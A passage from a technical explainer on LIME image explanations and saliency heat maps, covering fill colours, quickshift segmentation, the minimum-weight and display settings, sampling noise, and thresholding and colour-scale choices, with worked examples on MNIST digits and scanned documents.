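The default produces a blank map for a digit that the scorer classifies correctly and confidently. Real segments are rarely uniform, since most strokes have grey edges and a segment may include some background, but the weights can still be zero. Replacing a segment's pixels with their average leaves its total ink unchanged, so if the scorer depends only on that total, the weight is exactly zero. A network that responds to edges would respond differently, because a half-inked segment becomes a flat grey patch. The LIME weights would then depend partly on how badly the segments follow the ink.

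The black and mid-grey rows match the contributions measured from baselines of the same colours. The fill is in effect LIME's baseline, so a user who keeps the default fill is also using a particular baseline.

Garreau and Mardaoui showed how black pixels affect LIME's weights by applying a linear model to an image of a real digit. The model's coefficients increased towards the lower right corner. The segment in that corner had some of the highest coefficients, but LIME gave it a weight of zero because all its pixels were black.

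The default fill makes more sense for photographs, where averaging a segment removes its texture but keeps its colour and outline. These may still be enough for the classifier to recognise the object. Lindl and colleagues demonstrated this with a photograph that InceptionV3 labelled "band-aid". They tried eight fixed rules for the fill, including the segment's mean, the image's mean, the mean of the neighbouring segments and black. None of them gave the band-aid the highest weight, although a gradient map suggested it affected the network's output.

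Lindl and colleagues' alternative, LILI, fills hidden segments using LaMa, a network trained to complete photographs. LaMa sometimes restored the object it was meant to remove. When segments left thin edges of three rose hips visible, LaMa used those edges to redraw the hips. They therefore extended the hidden area a few pixels beyond each segment.

LILI ranked the band-aid first, and its altered images were much closer to real photographs. LILI scored 6.7 and ordinary LIME 30.5 on a standard measure of the difference between two sets of images, where lower is better. An earlier method with an older completion network scored 56.5, so generated content can be less realistic than flat colour. LILI took about 12 seconds per explanation, compared with 4 for LIME, and its rankings varied slightly more between runs.

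Lindl and colleagues also cropped 100 photographs to the area with the highest weights and measured how confidently the network classified the crop. LILI did somewhat better than LIME, but the average improvement was small compared with the differences between photographs. Compact regions that the network can recognise on their own score well on this test, so the result is only indirect evidence that LILI's weights are more accurate.

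### How quickshift divides a digit

The regression assigns weights only to whole segments, so the segmentation limits what LIME can find. Ribeiro and colleagues gave the example of a classifier that labels sepia-toned photographs "retro". The tone covers the whole image, so no set of segments can explain the label. More often, the relevant feature occupies a particular area, but the segments don't line up with that area.

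*How to scale hyperparameters for quickshift image segmentation* (Garreau, 2022) explains how the default algorithm, quickshift, works. Quickshift first gives each pixel a density, which is high if many nearby pixels have a similar colour. It then links each pixel to the closest pixel with a higher density, measuring distance by both position and colour. It cuts links longer than a set distance, and each group of pixels still connected becomes a segment.

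The algorithm links pixels only within a window that extends three times the "kernel size" in each direction. This setting, which is unrelated to LIME's kernel width, is 4 by default in LIME, so the window extends 12 pixels each way. LIME's default limit on link length is 200, which is too high to cut any links in an ordinary digit image. A segment therefore forms around each pixel that has the highest density in its window. Two such pixels must be at least 13 rows or columns apart, so a 28 by 28 digit image has room for at most nine segments. Most of them will mix ink and background.

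Reducing the kernel size to 1 shrinks the window to 3 pixels each way and allows up to 49 segments. Garreau's rule of thumb is that multiplying the kernel size by k divides the number of segments by about k², so going from 4 to 1 should give roughly 16 times as many. The rule ignores the edges of the image, which matter a lot in an image this small. In an earlier paper, Garreau and Mardaoui mention in passing that a kernel size of 1 gives "wider" segments, the opposite of what this rule implies.

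Quickshift also tends to cut flat areas into many segments, and in one of Garreau's photographs it divided a fairly uniform area into 56. Where pixels tie for the highest density, tiny random noise determines which ranks first, so the boundaries are partly arbitrary. Much of an MNIST image is flat black, and the gap at the top of a 4 is the same colour as the background outside it, so a different random seed can divide the area differently. Even with a grey or white fill, LIME may spread the gap's weight over several segments or combine it with that of irrelevant background.

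Putting two features in one segment can also hide their separate effects. For an image of a 9, with hidden segments filled in black, scorer one gives the upright a weight of 2 for "4" and the stroke that closes the top a weight of −3. If both fall into one segment, that segment gets −1, and the map doesn't show that the upright supports a 4.

### Segments on scanned documents

In *When Superpixels Fail on Documents*, Telnoff, Boros and colleagues (2026) measured how much segmentation matters. They trained a ResNet-50 on RVL-CDIP, a collection of 400,000 greyscale scans in 16 categories, and explained its predictions for invoices, budgets and forms. Their version of LIME used a black fill, Euclidean distance, a kernel width of 1 and no ridge penalty, so the results don't directly measure how the package behaves with its default settings.

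They compared quickshift and SLIC with plain grids and with boxes that a text-recognition system had drawn around the writing. SLIC is a clustering algorithm that produces compact segments. In the table, "agreement" is the rank correlation between the weights from repeated runs. "Insertion" is the average probability of the class as segments are restored to a masked page, highest weights first, and "deletion" is the average as they are removed in the same order. Good explanations should have high insertion and low deletion scores.

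| Segments | Agreement | R² | Insertion | Deletion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Quickshift | 0.43 | 0.39 | 0.08 | 0.07 |
| SLIC | 0.79 | 0.22 | 0.37 | 0.09 |
| Text boxes only | 0.93 | 0.56 | 0.76 | 0.03 |
| Text boxes and one background segment | 0.88 | 0.57 | 0.18 | 0.36 |
| Text boxes and a 30 × 10 grid | 0.62 | 0.29 | 0.27 | 0.09 |
| Plain 4 × 4 grid | 0.98 | 0.51 | 0.59 | 0.13 |

The table only partly supports Telnoff and colleagues' conclusion that segments should follow the structure of the document. The plain grid, which ignores the document's content, had the highest agreement, probably because it has only 16 segments. With fewer coefficients to estimate, the same number of samples gives a more stable result. Telnoff and colleagues also found that agreement fell as the number of segments rose.

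Text boxes alone had the best insertion and deletion scores. But adding one segment for everything outside the boxes reduced the insertion score from 0.76 to 0.18 and raised the deletion score from 0.03 to 0.36, although the boxes were the same. Much of the boxes' advantage must therefore come from how the method treats the background. With SLIC, the linear model had a low R². It reproduced only about a fifth of the variation in the network's probabilities, so its coefficients describe the network's behaviour poorly.

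Many RVL-CDIP documents carry identification codes that give classifiers a shortcut to the category, and earlier studies had shown that obscuring the codes lowers accuracy. Telnoff and colleagues examined 60 documents. With text boxes as segments, LIME gave the code the highest weight in 15 of them. With SLIC, the code was among the top five segments in only 5 of those 15, and its average rank in the other 10 was about 39. SLIC had merged the small code with the surrounding background.

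The comparison favours text boxes, because Telnoff and colleagues selected the 15 documents by the text-box ranking. We should therefore expect some drop in rank under any other method. A fall from first to 39th is still large, and the earlier studies independently suggest that the network uses the codes. An analyst who saw only the SLIC maps would probably have missed the codes.

### The package's MNIST example

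The package includes a notebook, an example program with its output, that uses LIME to explain a random forest trained on MNIST digits. Because three of the defaults suit digits badly, the notebook sets quickshift's kernel size to 1, fills hidden segments with black and draws 10,000 samples instead of 1,000.

The forest has only ten trees. If each tree casts a single vote, the probabilities move in steps of 0.1, and hiding a segment has no effect unless it changes a vote. A weight of 0.01 could mean that showing the segment adds one vote for the digit in a tenth of the samples. Changes this small are hard to distinguish from chance. If the linear model's errors are typically about 0.1, the standard error of a weight is about 0.006 with 1,000 samples and 0.002 with 10,000.

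Filling a blank segment with black doesn't change the image, so the segment's true effect is exactly zero, even if some of the forest's trees test whether those pixels are dark. The regression still gives these segments small nonzero weights because, by chance, each one is visible slightly more or slightly less often in samples with high probabilities. About half of the blank segments should get positive weights, and these can appear as highlights on empty background unless the display filters them out.

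## Minimum weight and the other display settings in LIME

After LIME's regression gives every segment a weight, a separate function in the package, `get_image_and_mask`, selects the segments to show. It has five settings.

| Setting | Default | What it controls |
|---|---|---|
| `positive_only` | on | show only segments with positive weights |
| `negative_only` | off | show only segments with negative weights |
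| `num_features` | 5 | the largest number of segments to show |
| `min_weight` | 0 | the smallest weight to show |
| `hide_rest` | off | blank out the rest of the image |

### How the function picks segments

In LIME's source code, the function stops with an error if `positive_only` and `negative_only` are both on. Since `positive_only` is on by default, a user who wants to see only negative segments has to turn it off and turn `negative_only` on. With both off, the function can show positive and negative segments together.

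The function then fetches the weights for the chosen label, which the regression step has already sorted by absolute size, largest first. It also creates a mask array of zeros to record the chosen segments, and a picture array that starts as a copy of the image, or as zeros if `hide_rest` is on.

In positive-only mode, the function selects the first `num_features` segments whose weight is above both zero and `min_weight`. It sets the mask to 1 over each selected segment and copies the segment's pixels into the picture. If `hide_rest` is off, the picture already contains those pixels, so the function returns the original image unchanged. The selection is then only in the mask, and the user's code has to draw it, for example as outlines. Negative-only mode does the same for negative weights.

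In two-sign mode, the function takes the first `num_features` segments regardless of sign, then skips any whose absolute weight is below `min_weight`. It marks segments with positive weight as 1 in the mask and green in the picture, and those with negative weight as −1 and red.

Positive-only mode excludes a segment whose weight exactly equals the minimum, while two-sign mode allows it. For example, with LIME's default fill colour, scorer one (2A + B − 3C) gives every uniform segment a weight of zero. Unless rounding errors make the weights nonzero, positive-only mode with a minimum of 0 then shows nothing, while two-sign mode shows five segments, all painted green as if they supported the label.

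`hide_rest` sets the rest of the image to zeros. This produces the grey described in the documentation if pixel values run from −1 to 1, as they do for Inception networks, where zero is mid-grey. If they run from 0 to 255, zero is black. In an image of a digit, `hide_rest` therefore makes a highlighted blank segment invisible, because both the segment and the hidden area are black.

### The same weights in two modes

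Suppose LIME gives six segments of a digit the weights −0.30, +0.20, −0.12, +0.08, +0.03 and +0.004, and the user asks for three features. The table shows which segments appear at three minimum weights.

| Minimum | Positive-only mode | Two-sign mode |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | +0.20, +0.08, +0.03 | −0.30, +0.20, −0.12 |
| 0.01 | +0.20, +0.08, +0.03 | −0.30, +0.20, −0.12 |
| 0.1 | +0.20 | −0.30, +0.20, −0.12 |

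With a minimum of 0.01, switching from positive-only to two-sign mode adds the two opposing segments but removes two supporting ones, with weights of +0.08 and +0.03. Positive-only mode removes negative weights before filling the three places, while in two-sign mode negative weights take two of them. The missing segments still support the label, although a viewer comparing the two pictures might think they had stopped doing so.

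In two-sign mode, the limit on the number of segments and the minimum weight both use the absolute size of the weights, so applying the minimum first would leave the same segments. To see the strongest segments of each sign, a user can call the function twice, once for positive weights and once for negative ones.

Raising the minimum from 0 to 0.01 changes nothing in this example, because the count of three already excludes the segment weighted +0.004. With the default count of five, positive-only mode would show that segment at a minimum of 0 and hide it at 0.01. A published minimum is therefore hard to interpret without the count.

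The function that fits the linear model has a separate `num_features` setting. Its default is 100,000, so the model normally uses every segment. If a user sets it to 3, the package selects three segments before the final fit, and the others get no weight. In the example, selecting by absolute weight would keep the segments weighted −0.30, +0.20 and −0.12. A positive-only display could then show only one segment, however many it was set to show. *Source code for lime_image* from DIANNA, a library that wraps LIME, passes the same number to both functions, 10 by default.

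### What a minimum of 0.01 means

LIME normally fits probabilities, so a weight of 0.01 means that the label's probability is on average about one percentage point higher in samples that show the segment than in samples that hide it. These samples hide about half the image, so hiding only that segment in the intact image could have a quite different effect. For example, in scorer two, min(1, A + B), each stroke has a weight of 0.5 with a black fill, although hiding just one of them doesn't change the score.

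If the user's classifier function returns raw scores, a weight of 0.01 is a hundredth of a raw-score unit. A minimum weight of 0.2 would show scorer one's crossbar if LIME fits the raw score, where the crossbar's weight is 1, and hide it if LIME fits the probability, where its weight is about 0.15.

Changing the segmentation can also change what a given minimum weight hides. Suppose LIME gives a segment a weight of 0.024 for a linear scorer. If a finer segmentation splits it into four parts that contribute equally, each part gets 0.006. A minimum of 0.01 shows the original segment but hides all four parts, although their total contribution is the same.

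The loss can be much greater when a score depends on a combination of segments. With Garreau and Mardaoui's shape detector, a segment that contains the whole shape gets a weight of 1. If the shape spans eight segments, each gets 1/128, or about 0.008. At a minimum weight of 0.01, the map would be blank even though the detector depends entirely on that shape.

In *Using Stratified Sampling to Improve LIME Image Explanations*, Rashid, Amparore and colleagues (2024) used LIME to explain a network's classification of a hyena photograph, which was correct and had a probability of 99.46%. They divided the image into 50, 100, 150 and 200 segments, and the weights became very small and nearly uniform as the number of segments grew. They argue that with many segments, nearly all samples have about half the image hidden, and the network may return about the same probability for all of them, which leaves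 almost no variation for the regression to fit.

Their remedy draws a different visibility rate for each sample, so some samples hide little of the image and others hide most of it, and adjusts the samples' weights in the regression to correct for this. On 150 ImageNet photographs, the resulting LIME weights varied more from segment to segment. That is only weak evidence of better explanations, since random noise also makes weights vary. A more convincing result is that the maps of the hyena photograph kept highlighting the same spot as the segmentation changed.

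Rashid and colleagues also repeat the earlier claim that only the ratios between LIME weights are meaningful, not their scale. This is a good reason not to reuse a fixed minimum weight across images, but the claim is too strong as a general rule. A weight's absolute size can still be read in percentage points, and a user needs it to judge whether the weight stands out from sampling noise.

### Sampling noise and the minimum

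How many useless segments pass the minimum by chance depends on the standard error of their weights. If each segment is visible in about half of n samples, the standard error is approximately

SE = 2s / √n,

where s is the residual spread, the typical difference between the classifier's probability and the linear model's prediction. The following table is an illustration with s = 0.2, not a measurement. It gives the share of useless segments that would pass a minimum of 0.01, assuming that `num_features` leaves room for them.

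| Samples | Standard error | Pass in positive-only mode | Pass in two-sign mode |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0.013 | 21% | 43% |
| 10,000 | 0.004 | 0.6% | 1.2% |

If a digit has 40 useless segments and LIME uses 1,000 samples, about eight or nine of those segments would appear as support for the label. With 10,000 samples, only about one would appear in every four images. The MNIST notebook uses 10,000 samples with its minimum weight of 0.01, so copying that minimum but keeping the package's default of 1,000 samples gives a much noisier picture.

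Noise can also hide real effects. With 1,000 samples, a segment with a true weight of 0.02 would get an estimated weight below 0.01 in 21% of runs.

A display limited to a few segments can still include noise, because it shows the segments with the largest weights, and the largest of many noisy weights can be fairly big. With 40 useless segments and 1,000 samples, the highest weight would typically be about 0.027. If only two segments have real positive effects, the other three in a top-five display would be noise.

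LIME's selections change from run to run. Bansal and colleagues found that its maps for photographs often changed with the random seed and the number of samples. *S-LIME* (2021) ran LIME 100 times on one case from a table of breast cancer data, with 1,000 samples per run, and selected five features each time, but only three features appeared consistently. Part of that instability came from LASSO, a regression method that sets many coefficients to zero. LIME doesn't use LASSO for images by default. *S-LIME* addresses the instability by drawing more samples until a statistical test indicates that the selection is stable.

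In *SLICE*, Bora, Terhörst and colleagues (2024) looked at the signs of the weights. For a photograph of a cat, some of the five segments with the most positive weights in one run had negative weights in another. Their method refits the regression on 10,000 random resamplings of the data, removes segments whose sign is unstable, and repeats this until only stable segments remain. It also fills hidden segments with a blur adjusted for each image and network.

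A comparison of SLICE and LIME used 100 photographs and two networks, with 20 runs for each of the 200 photograph-network pairs. SLICE's signs and rankings were significantly more consistent than LIME's, and it found stable segments in all but one of the pairs. *Reproducibility Study of 'SLICE'* confirmed the higher consistency, using an additional collection of photographs.

A stable sign shows that a weight is distinguishable from zero, but the weight may still be too small to matter. With enough samples, even a segment that raises the probability by a tenth of a percentage point would have a stable sign. A fixed minimum removes small effects but can let through noise, so it makes sense to use both criteria.

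### Every highlight looks equally strong

In positive-only mode, the mask contains a 1 for every selected segment, so segments with weights of 0.20 and 0.011 are highlighted identically. The viewer can't tell whether one segment dominates or ten contribute equally.

Two-sign mode doesn't show strength either. It paints a segment by setting its green or red channel to the highest value anywhere in the image. In a photograph, this gives every selected segment the same full amount of green or red, mixed with its other two channels.

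LIME needs colour images, so it represents an MNIST digit with three identical channels. Setting the green channel to its maximum leaves a fully inked pixel white, because all three channels are already at their maximum, but turns a blank pixel bright green. If a supporting segment consists of a stroke and some surrounding background, the background turns green and the stroke stays white, even if the classifier depends only on the stroke.

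VisuaLIME's developers give this colouring as one reason for rewriting LIME for images. They call it "somewhat misleading" because the strength of the colour does not depend on the segment's weight. They say it depends on the highest channel value within the segment. The code above uses the highest value in the whole image, but their criticism holds in both cases.

Shading the segments by weight fixes this. Lindl and colleagues show the ten segments with the largest absolute weights and use darker green for larger positive weights. DIANNA can return the weights instead of the mask, which lets the user choose a colour scale.

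### Reading the MNIST notebook

The LIME package's MNIST notebook explains the classification of one digit in two panels. Both set the minimum weight to 0.01 and show up to ten features. The first panel shows only features with positive weights, while the second also includes those with negative weights.

The second panel is hard to read because the notebook colours the areas LIME did not select. It draws the panel with `label2rgb`, a function from the image library skimage that gives each number in a mask its own colour and treats one chosen number as background. The background is set to 0, which would be right for the original mask, where 0 means "not selected". But the notebook passes in 3 minus the mask, so supporting segments become 2, opposing segments become 4, and everything else becomes 3. No pixel is then 0, so none is treated as background. The panel has no legend, so a viewer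 could easily mistake the largest coloured area for evidence when it contains only what LIME left out. Setting the background to 3 would fix this.

Painting the picture twice also affects how bright some areas look. `get_image_and_mask` first paints some areas green or red. `label2rgb` then converts the picture to grey before adding its own colours, which turns the green into a light grey and the red into a dark one. Blank areas that support the label therefore look brighter than blank areas that oppose it, regardless of the size of their weights.

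Next, the notebook draws a positive-only panel for each of the ten digits, again with a minimum weight of 0.01 but with up to 1,000 features allowed. A digit image has far fewer than 1,000 segments, so the feature limit no longer excludes any. The panel for the true digit can therefore show more regions than the earlier positive-only panel, even though the weights are the same.

The image almost inevitably has "positive" regions even for digits that it doesn't resemble. The ten probabilities always add up to 1, and LIME fits all ten regressions to the same samples, so each segment's ten weights add up to zero. A segment with a negative weight for one digit must therefore have a positive weight for at least one other.

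Suppose showing a segment lowers the probability of a 4 by ten percentage points. If the other nine digits gain equally, each gets a weight of about 0.011, which is above the minimum, so the segment is highlighted in all nine of their panels. If the drop is eight points, each weight is about 0.009, which is below the minimum, and the segment is highlighted in none of them. A highlight in the panel for "3" is therefore weak evidence that the forest detected anything like a 3 in the image.

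The notebook's last example is an 8 that the forest classified as a 9, again with a positive-only panel for each digit. The panel for "9" shows what raised the probability of a 9, but not why the forest mistakenly gave 9 a higher probability than 8. In the following made-up example, the forest's choice depends mostly on a segment that neither panel would show.

| Segment | Weight for 9 | Weight for 8 | Difference | Shown at a minimum of 0.01 |
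|---|---|---|---|---|
| Upper loop | +0.06 | +0.05 | +0.01 | in both panels |
| Lower left | +0.005 | −0.08 | +0.085 | in neither panel |

The lower left of the image barely supports a 9, but it counts strongly against an 8. Subtracting the weights for 8 from the weights for 9 and displaying the differences would explain the mistake better. This is valid because, as Garreau and Mardaoui proved, LIME's explanation of a sum of functions is the sum of their explanations, apart from sampling noise and a small effect of the ridge penalty, and the same holds for differences.

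### Minimums in other tools and papers

Another notebook in the package explains a photograph classified by an Inception network in Keras, a neural-network library. One of its pictures shows positive and negative segments whose weights are at least 0.1 in absolute value, ten times the minimum for MNIST. If no weight is negative, only about ten segments can reach 0.1, because the weights and the constant must add up to a prediction of at most about 1. With 1,000 samples and a residual spread of 0.2, a weight of 0.1 is about eight standard errors, so noise alone would almost never produce one. But this minimum also hides a segment that changes the prediction by nine percentage points, and the map could be blank if the classifier's evidence is spread over many small segments.

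At the other extreme, *Enhanced Multi-Class Classification of Gastrointestinal Endoscopic Images with Interpretable Deep Learning Model* (Kamble, Bandodkar and colleagues, 2025) used a minimum weight of 0. Its network sorts images from inside the digestive tract into eight categories, such as polyps and ulcerative colitis, with 94.25% accuracy. The paper used LIME with 1,000 samples and showed up to five positive segments as yellow overlays, to help clinicians see which regions affect a prediction.

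Kamble and colleagues write that a minimum weight of 0 ensures that the explanation includes every segment with a positive weight, but a count of five leaves out any positive segments after the fifth, however large their weights. The settings also highlight segments that don't matter. About half of all useless segments get positive weights, so nearly every image will have five segments to display, even if the network depends on only one. The paper says that the yellow areas "significantly influence" the predictions, but these settings don't test for significance.

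The display function in the R version of LIME, *Display image explanations as superpixel areas*, instead defaults to a weight threshold of 0.02 with no limit on the number of segments. If the user asks for negative segments, it filters them separately and draws them in a second panel, so they can't displace positive ones. It also prints the label's probability and the linear model's fit (R²) next to the picture, so viewers can see when the weights come from a poor fit.

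Applying each tool's rule to the same six weights, −0.30, +0.20, −0.12, +0.08, +0.03 and +0.004, gives quite different pictures.

| Display rule | Segments shown |
|---|---|
| Package default, also used by Kamble and colleagues | +0.20, +0.08, +0.03, +0.004 |
| MNIST notebook, positive-only | +0.20, +0.08, +0.03 |
| MNIST notebook, two-sign | −0.30, +0.20, −0.12, +0.08, +0.03 |
| Keras notebook, minimum of 0.1 | −0.30, +0.20, −0.12 |
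| R version, default | +0.20, +0.08, +0.03 |
| DIANNA, default | all six |

VisuaLIME replaces the minimum with a limit on area. According to VisuaLIME's *High-level interface*, the software adds segments in order of decreasing weight until they cover a chosen share of the image, 20% by default. On an MNIST digit, that is about 157 pixels. If the user asks for both supporting and opposing segments, the software divides the area evenly between them. The user can set a number of segments instead of an area.

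An area limit works the same way for raw scores and probabilities, and it keeps the highlighted area similar in size when the segmentation changes. The highlighted segments can still change, because splitting a segment gives each part a smaller weight and a lower rank. The main disadvantage is that the rule colours about a fifth of the image whether the evidence fills half of it or one small corner. Dividing the area evenly can also give weak opposing segments as much space as strong supporting ones.

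VisuaLIME makes this worse because it draws only 64 samples by default. It hides each segment with probability 0.33, so with a residual spread of 0.2, the standard error of a weight would be about 0.05, four times as large as with LIME's default settings. The ranking of segments used to fill the 20% could be mostly noise after the first few.

### Choosing and reporting a minimum

The minimum weight should be well above the noise and equal to the smallest effect the user cares about. If the standard error is 0.013 and only effects of at least five percentage points matter, a minimum of 0.05 meets both requirements. If effects of one point matter, the user needs more samples, because a minimum of 0.01 would be below the standard error. With a residual spread of 0.2, it takes 14,400 samples to make 0.01 equal to three standard errors.

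Digit images make the noise easy to measure. With a black fill, any weight that LIME gives an entirely blank segment is noise, so the largest absolute weight among the blank segments is a reasonable lower limit for the minimum weight. An estimate from a few blank segments is rough, but repeating the run with new samples improves it. The method doesn't work with a grey or white fill, because blank segments can then have real effects.

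For photographs, the user can run LIME several times and see how much each segment's weight varies. The segments must stay the same across runs, or the weights will belong to different regions. By default, the package picks a new random seed for quickshift in each run. Setting `random_seed` fixes the segments while letting the samples vary. Telnoff and colleagues tried between 100 and 8,000 samples on scanned documents and found that segments based on the page's text and layout needed fewer samples for stable results. Enough runs and samples for one segmentation may therefore be too few for another.

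Setting the minimum as a fraction of the largest weight would avoid the problem of units, but it would always highlight something, even in a map of pure noise. Whatever the rule, the user should choose it before looking at the highlights. Otherwise it is tempting to raise the minimum until the distracting patches disappear and the picture matches what the user expected the classifier to use.

To interpret a LIME picture, a reader needs the caption to include the label, whether LIME fitted raw scores or probabilities, the fill colour, the number of segments and samples, R², both values of `num_features`, the sign mode and the minimum weight. It also helps to state how much weight the picture leaves out. In the example with six segments, a positive-only picture with three features and a minimum of 0.01 shows weights that add up to +0.31 and omits weights that add up to about −0.42. The picture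 therefore shows only support for the label, even though the evidence against it is stronger.

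## Thresholds, clipping and colour scales in heat maps

Gradients, integrated gradients, Grad-CAM and RISE give every pixel its own weight, so a display has to represent hundreds or thousands of different numbers. It can binarise the map, showing the pixels above a threshold and hiding the rest, or it can draw a heat map, which represents the weights as a range of colours. A heat map also has thresholds, because its colour scale has a lowest and a highest value, and weights beyond either end get the colour at that end.

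### Five rules for choosing pixels

The simplest rule shows every pixel whose weight exceeds a fixed value, as LIME's `min_weight` does for segments. The other common rules set the threshold relative to the values in the map itself.

One relative rule sets the threshold at a fraction of the largest weight. Researchers who use saliency maps to locate objects have often chosen 0.2, and *MinMaxCAM* (2021) reports that the original paper on class activation mapping (CAM) and several of its successors did so. Another rule shows the k pixels with the largest weights. A percentile rule does the same but makes k a fixed share of the image's pixels, so a cut at the 95th percentile shows 5% of them, or 39 on an MNIST digit.

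Otsu's method, which comes from image processing, looks for a natural break. It tries every possible cut and picks the one that maximises

n₁n₂(m₁ − m₂)²,

where n₁ and n₂ are the numbers of pixels above and below the cut, and m₁ and m₂ are their average weights.

The table compares the rules by the number of pixels each one shows in three ten-pixel maps. The first map has the weights 0.90, 0.50, 0.45, 0.40, 0.12, 0.10, 0.08, 0.05, 0.03 and 0.02. The second is the same except that its largest weight is 5.00. The third contains only noise, with weights of 0.010, 0.009, 0.007, 0.006, 0.005, 0.004, 0.003 and three of 0.001.

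| Rule | First map | With outlier | Noise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Above 0.3 | 4 | 4 | 0 |
| Above 20% of the maximum | 4 | 1 | 7 |
| Three largest | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| Above the 80th percentile | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| Otsu | 4 | 1 | 5 |

Only the fixed threshold leaves the noise map blank. The 20% rule shows more pixels in the noise map than in the first map, because no single weight dominates the noise. After the outlier is added, the 20% rule and Otsu's method hide three pixels whose weights haven't changed.

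A relative rule always highlights something unless all the weights are equal, so it can't show that a map is empty. Scorer two, min(1, A + B), has a gradient of zero when both strokes are present. If rounding errors in a real network turned those zeros into numbers around 10⁻⁹, a relative rule would highlight the largest errors just as it highlights real evidence. Printing the largest weight next to the picture would reveal the problem.

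The fixed threshold has the opposite weakness, since it depends on the scale of the weights. Dividing all the weights in the first map by 100 would leave their relative sizes unchanged but hide every pixel. This can happen with gradients of the softmax probability, which shrink as the network becomes more confident.

A cut-off given as a fixed grey level can be relative to each map's maximum. *Morphology-Enhanced CAM-Guided SAM for weakly supervised Breast Lesion Segmentation* (2023) compares five CAM methods at grey levels from 180 to 210, but leaves out Grad-CAM at 210 because it could not segment lesions at that level. If software first stretches each map to run from 0 to 255, as is common, a grey level of 210 is 82% of that map's maximum.

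Percentile thresholds can select blank pixels in images of digits, because many weights can be exactly zero. Suppose a digit has 150 inked pixels, and the map shows contributions relative to a black baseline. The other 634 pixels, 81% of the image, have a weight of zero. Showing the top 20% means showing 157 pixels, which must include at least seven blank ones, chosen arbitrarily.

No single fraction of a heat map's maximum works as a threshold for every image. *A multi-weight self-matching visual explanation for cnns on sar images* (2025) uses heat maps to locate targets in radar images. A threshold at 45% of the maximum gave a satisfactory box around the target, while 30% included too much background and higher thresholds covered only part of the target. The best of three thresholds also differed from image to image.

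### Stretching weights over a colour scale

Software usually rescales a map to run from 0 to 1 before colouring it or applying a threshold such as 0.2. Choe, Oh and colleagues (2020) describe two ways to do this in *Evaluating Weakly Supervised Object Localization Methods Right*. Max normalisation divides every weight by the largest one. Min-max normalisation first subtracts the smallest weight from every weight, so the smallest becomes 0.

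The two can look very different if some weights are negative. Scorer one computes 2A + B − 3C. For a 4 with a small hook in its gap, the contributions measured from a black baseline are 2 for the upright, 1 for the crossbar, −0.6 for the hook and 0 for the blank background.

| | Upright | Crossbar | Hook | Background |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Contribution | 2 | 1 | −0.6 | 0 |
| Max normalisation | 1 | 0.5 | −0.3 | 0 |
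| Min-max normalisation | 1 | 0.62 | 0 | 0.23 |

A threshold of 0.2 shows the two strokes after max normalisation, but after min-max normalisation it shows the strokes and the entire background, leaving only the hook dark. Taking absolute values before scaling removes the background but gives the hook a value of 0.3, so the hook appears as a third piece of support for the 4. A colour scale with a neutral colour at zero and a different colour on each side avoids both problems. *Challenges in explaining deep learning models for data with biological variation* (Tětková, Dreier and colleagues, 2024) uses one that runs from red through white to green.

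Outliers affect colour scales as well as thresholds. Smilkov and colleagues observed that a few pixels often have much larger gradients than the rest. If the brightest colour stands for the largest weight, the other pixels can be so dark that the map looks almost entirely black. Smilkov and colleagues therefore used percentile clipping, and found it sufficient to cap the weights at the 99th percentile. With absolute values, the brightness of a pixel with weight w is then

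min(|w|, c) / c,

where c is the 99th percentile of the absolute weights.

Suppose the largest weight is 5 and the clipping threshold c is 0.2. A pixel with a weight of 0.1 has a brightness of 2% without clipping and 50% with it. Clipping makes moderate weights visible, but it also makes a weight of 5 look the same as a weight of 0.2, so a viewer can no longer tell whether one pixel dominates the map.

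On an MNIST digit, the top 1% is about eight pixels. If fewer than eight pixels have any weight, the 99th percentile is zero and the formula divides by zero. This is unlikely with gradients, but it could happen with a method that selects very few pixels.

The explainer gives each pixel of a colour photograph three weights, for red, green and blue, so drawing a heat map requires combining them into one number. Tětková and colleagues compare several ways to do this. If the weights are 0.3, −0.3 and 0, their average is 0, their maximum is 0.3 and their root mean square is about 0.24. Root mean square discards the sign, as does taking the largest absolute value. The same pixel can therefore be blank or bright depending on the method.

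### One scale per image or one for all

If software scales each map separately, every map contains a pixel in the brightest colour. The gradient of scorer one's probability for "4" is more than five times as strong for a 9 as for a 4, but the two maps look identical after this scaling. Tětková and colleagues, who explained networks that detect damaged barley grains, call this a neglected problem. They recommend a shared scale for each explanation method that tops out at the 99th percentile over the whole set of maps, so that equal colours mean equal weights.

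A shared colour scale is clearly better for comparing images, provided that their weights are comparable. Gradients of the probability are not comparable across images. Confidently classified digits would look nearly black on a shared scale, and a viewer might conclude that the network had found no evidence in them. Using gradients of the raw scores avoids this problem.

Scaling can also change which of two classes a pixel appears to favour. To show which pixels favour a cat over a dog, Smilkov and colleagues scaled the map for each class to run from 0 to 1 and then subtracted one from the other. Suppose the weights run from 0 to 10 for "cat" and from 0 to 1 for "dog", and one pixel has a weight of 5 for "cat" and 1 for "dog". Its scaled values are 0.5 and 1, so the difference map assigns it to the dog, although it affects the cat's score five times as much. Subtracting the weights before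 scaling would assign it to the cat.

### A percentile inside the network

Kim and colleagues developed RectGrad, which applies a percentile threshold while computing the pixel weights. They attributed noisy gradient maps to irrelevant features that pass through the network, so RectGrad tries to block these features at every layer. At each ReLU, it multiplies the unit's output by the gradient coming back to it, and passes the gradient on only if this product exceeds the q-th percentile of the products in that layer. Finally, it multiplies the result by the input image and usually sets negative values to zero.

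RectGrad sets its threshold at a percentile, q, of the products of activation and gradient. On photographs of a cabbage butterfly, its maps were incomprehensible at q = 0, became much clearer by q = 20, and then hardly changed until q = 80. Most ReLU outputs are zero, so most of the products are zero too, and any percentile in this range gives a threshold of about zero. With a threshold of zero, RectGrad is the same as guided backpropagation multiplied by the input, which tends to reproduce the photograph.

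With q between 80 and 90, the maps highlighted the butterfly together with flowers or grass, and above 95 they highlighted mainly the spots on its wings. A viewer who saw only a map with q above 95 might conclude that the network ignored the flowers. Kim and colleagues suggest that the spots may have had the most influence on the decision, but the choice of q determined how much of the other evidence the map left out.

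Kim and colleagues used q = 98 when comparing RectGrad with other methods. RectGrad's maps would have looked cleaner just because they contained fewer pixels, so they also cut the other methods' finished maps at the 95th percentile, which left a similar number of pixels visible. In an experiment with a useless random patch in the corner of every image, one version of RectGrad still put the least weight on the patch, though DeepLIFT did similarly well.

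Matching the number of visible pixels is a good precaution, and it supports the RectGrad paper's claim that a threshold applied at the end can't replace one applied at every layer. A threshold on the finished map can only hide pixels, while RectGrad's thresholds change the pixels' weights, because blocking a unit changes every gradient that would have passed through it.

### How thresholds inflated progress in localisation

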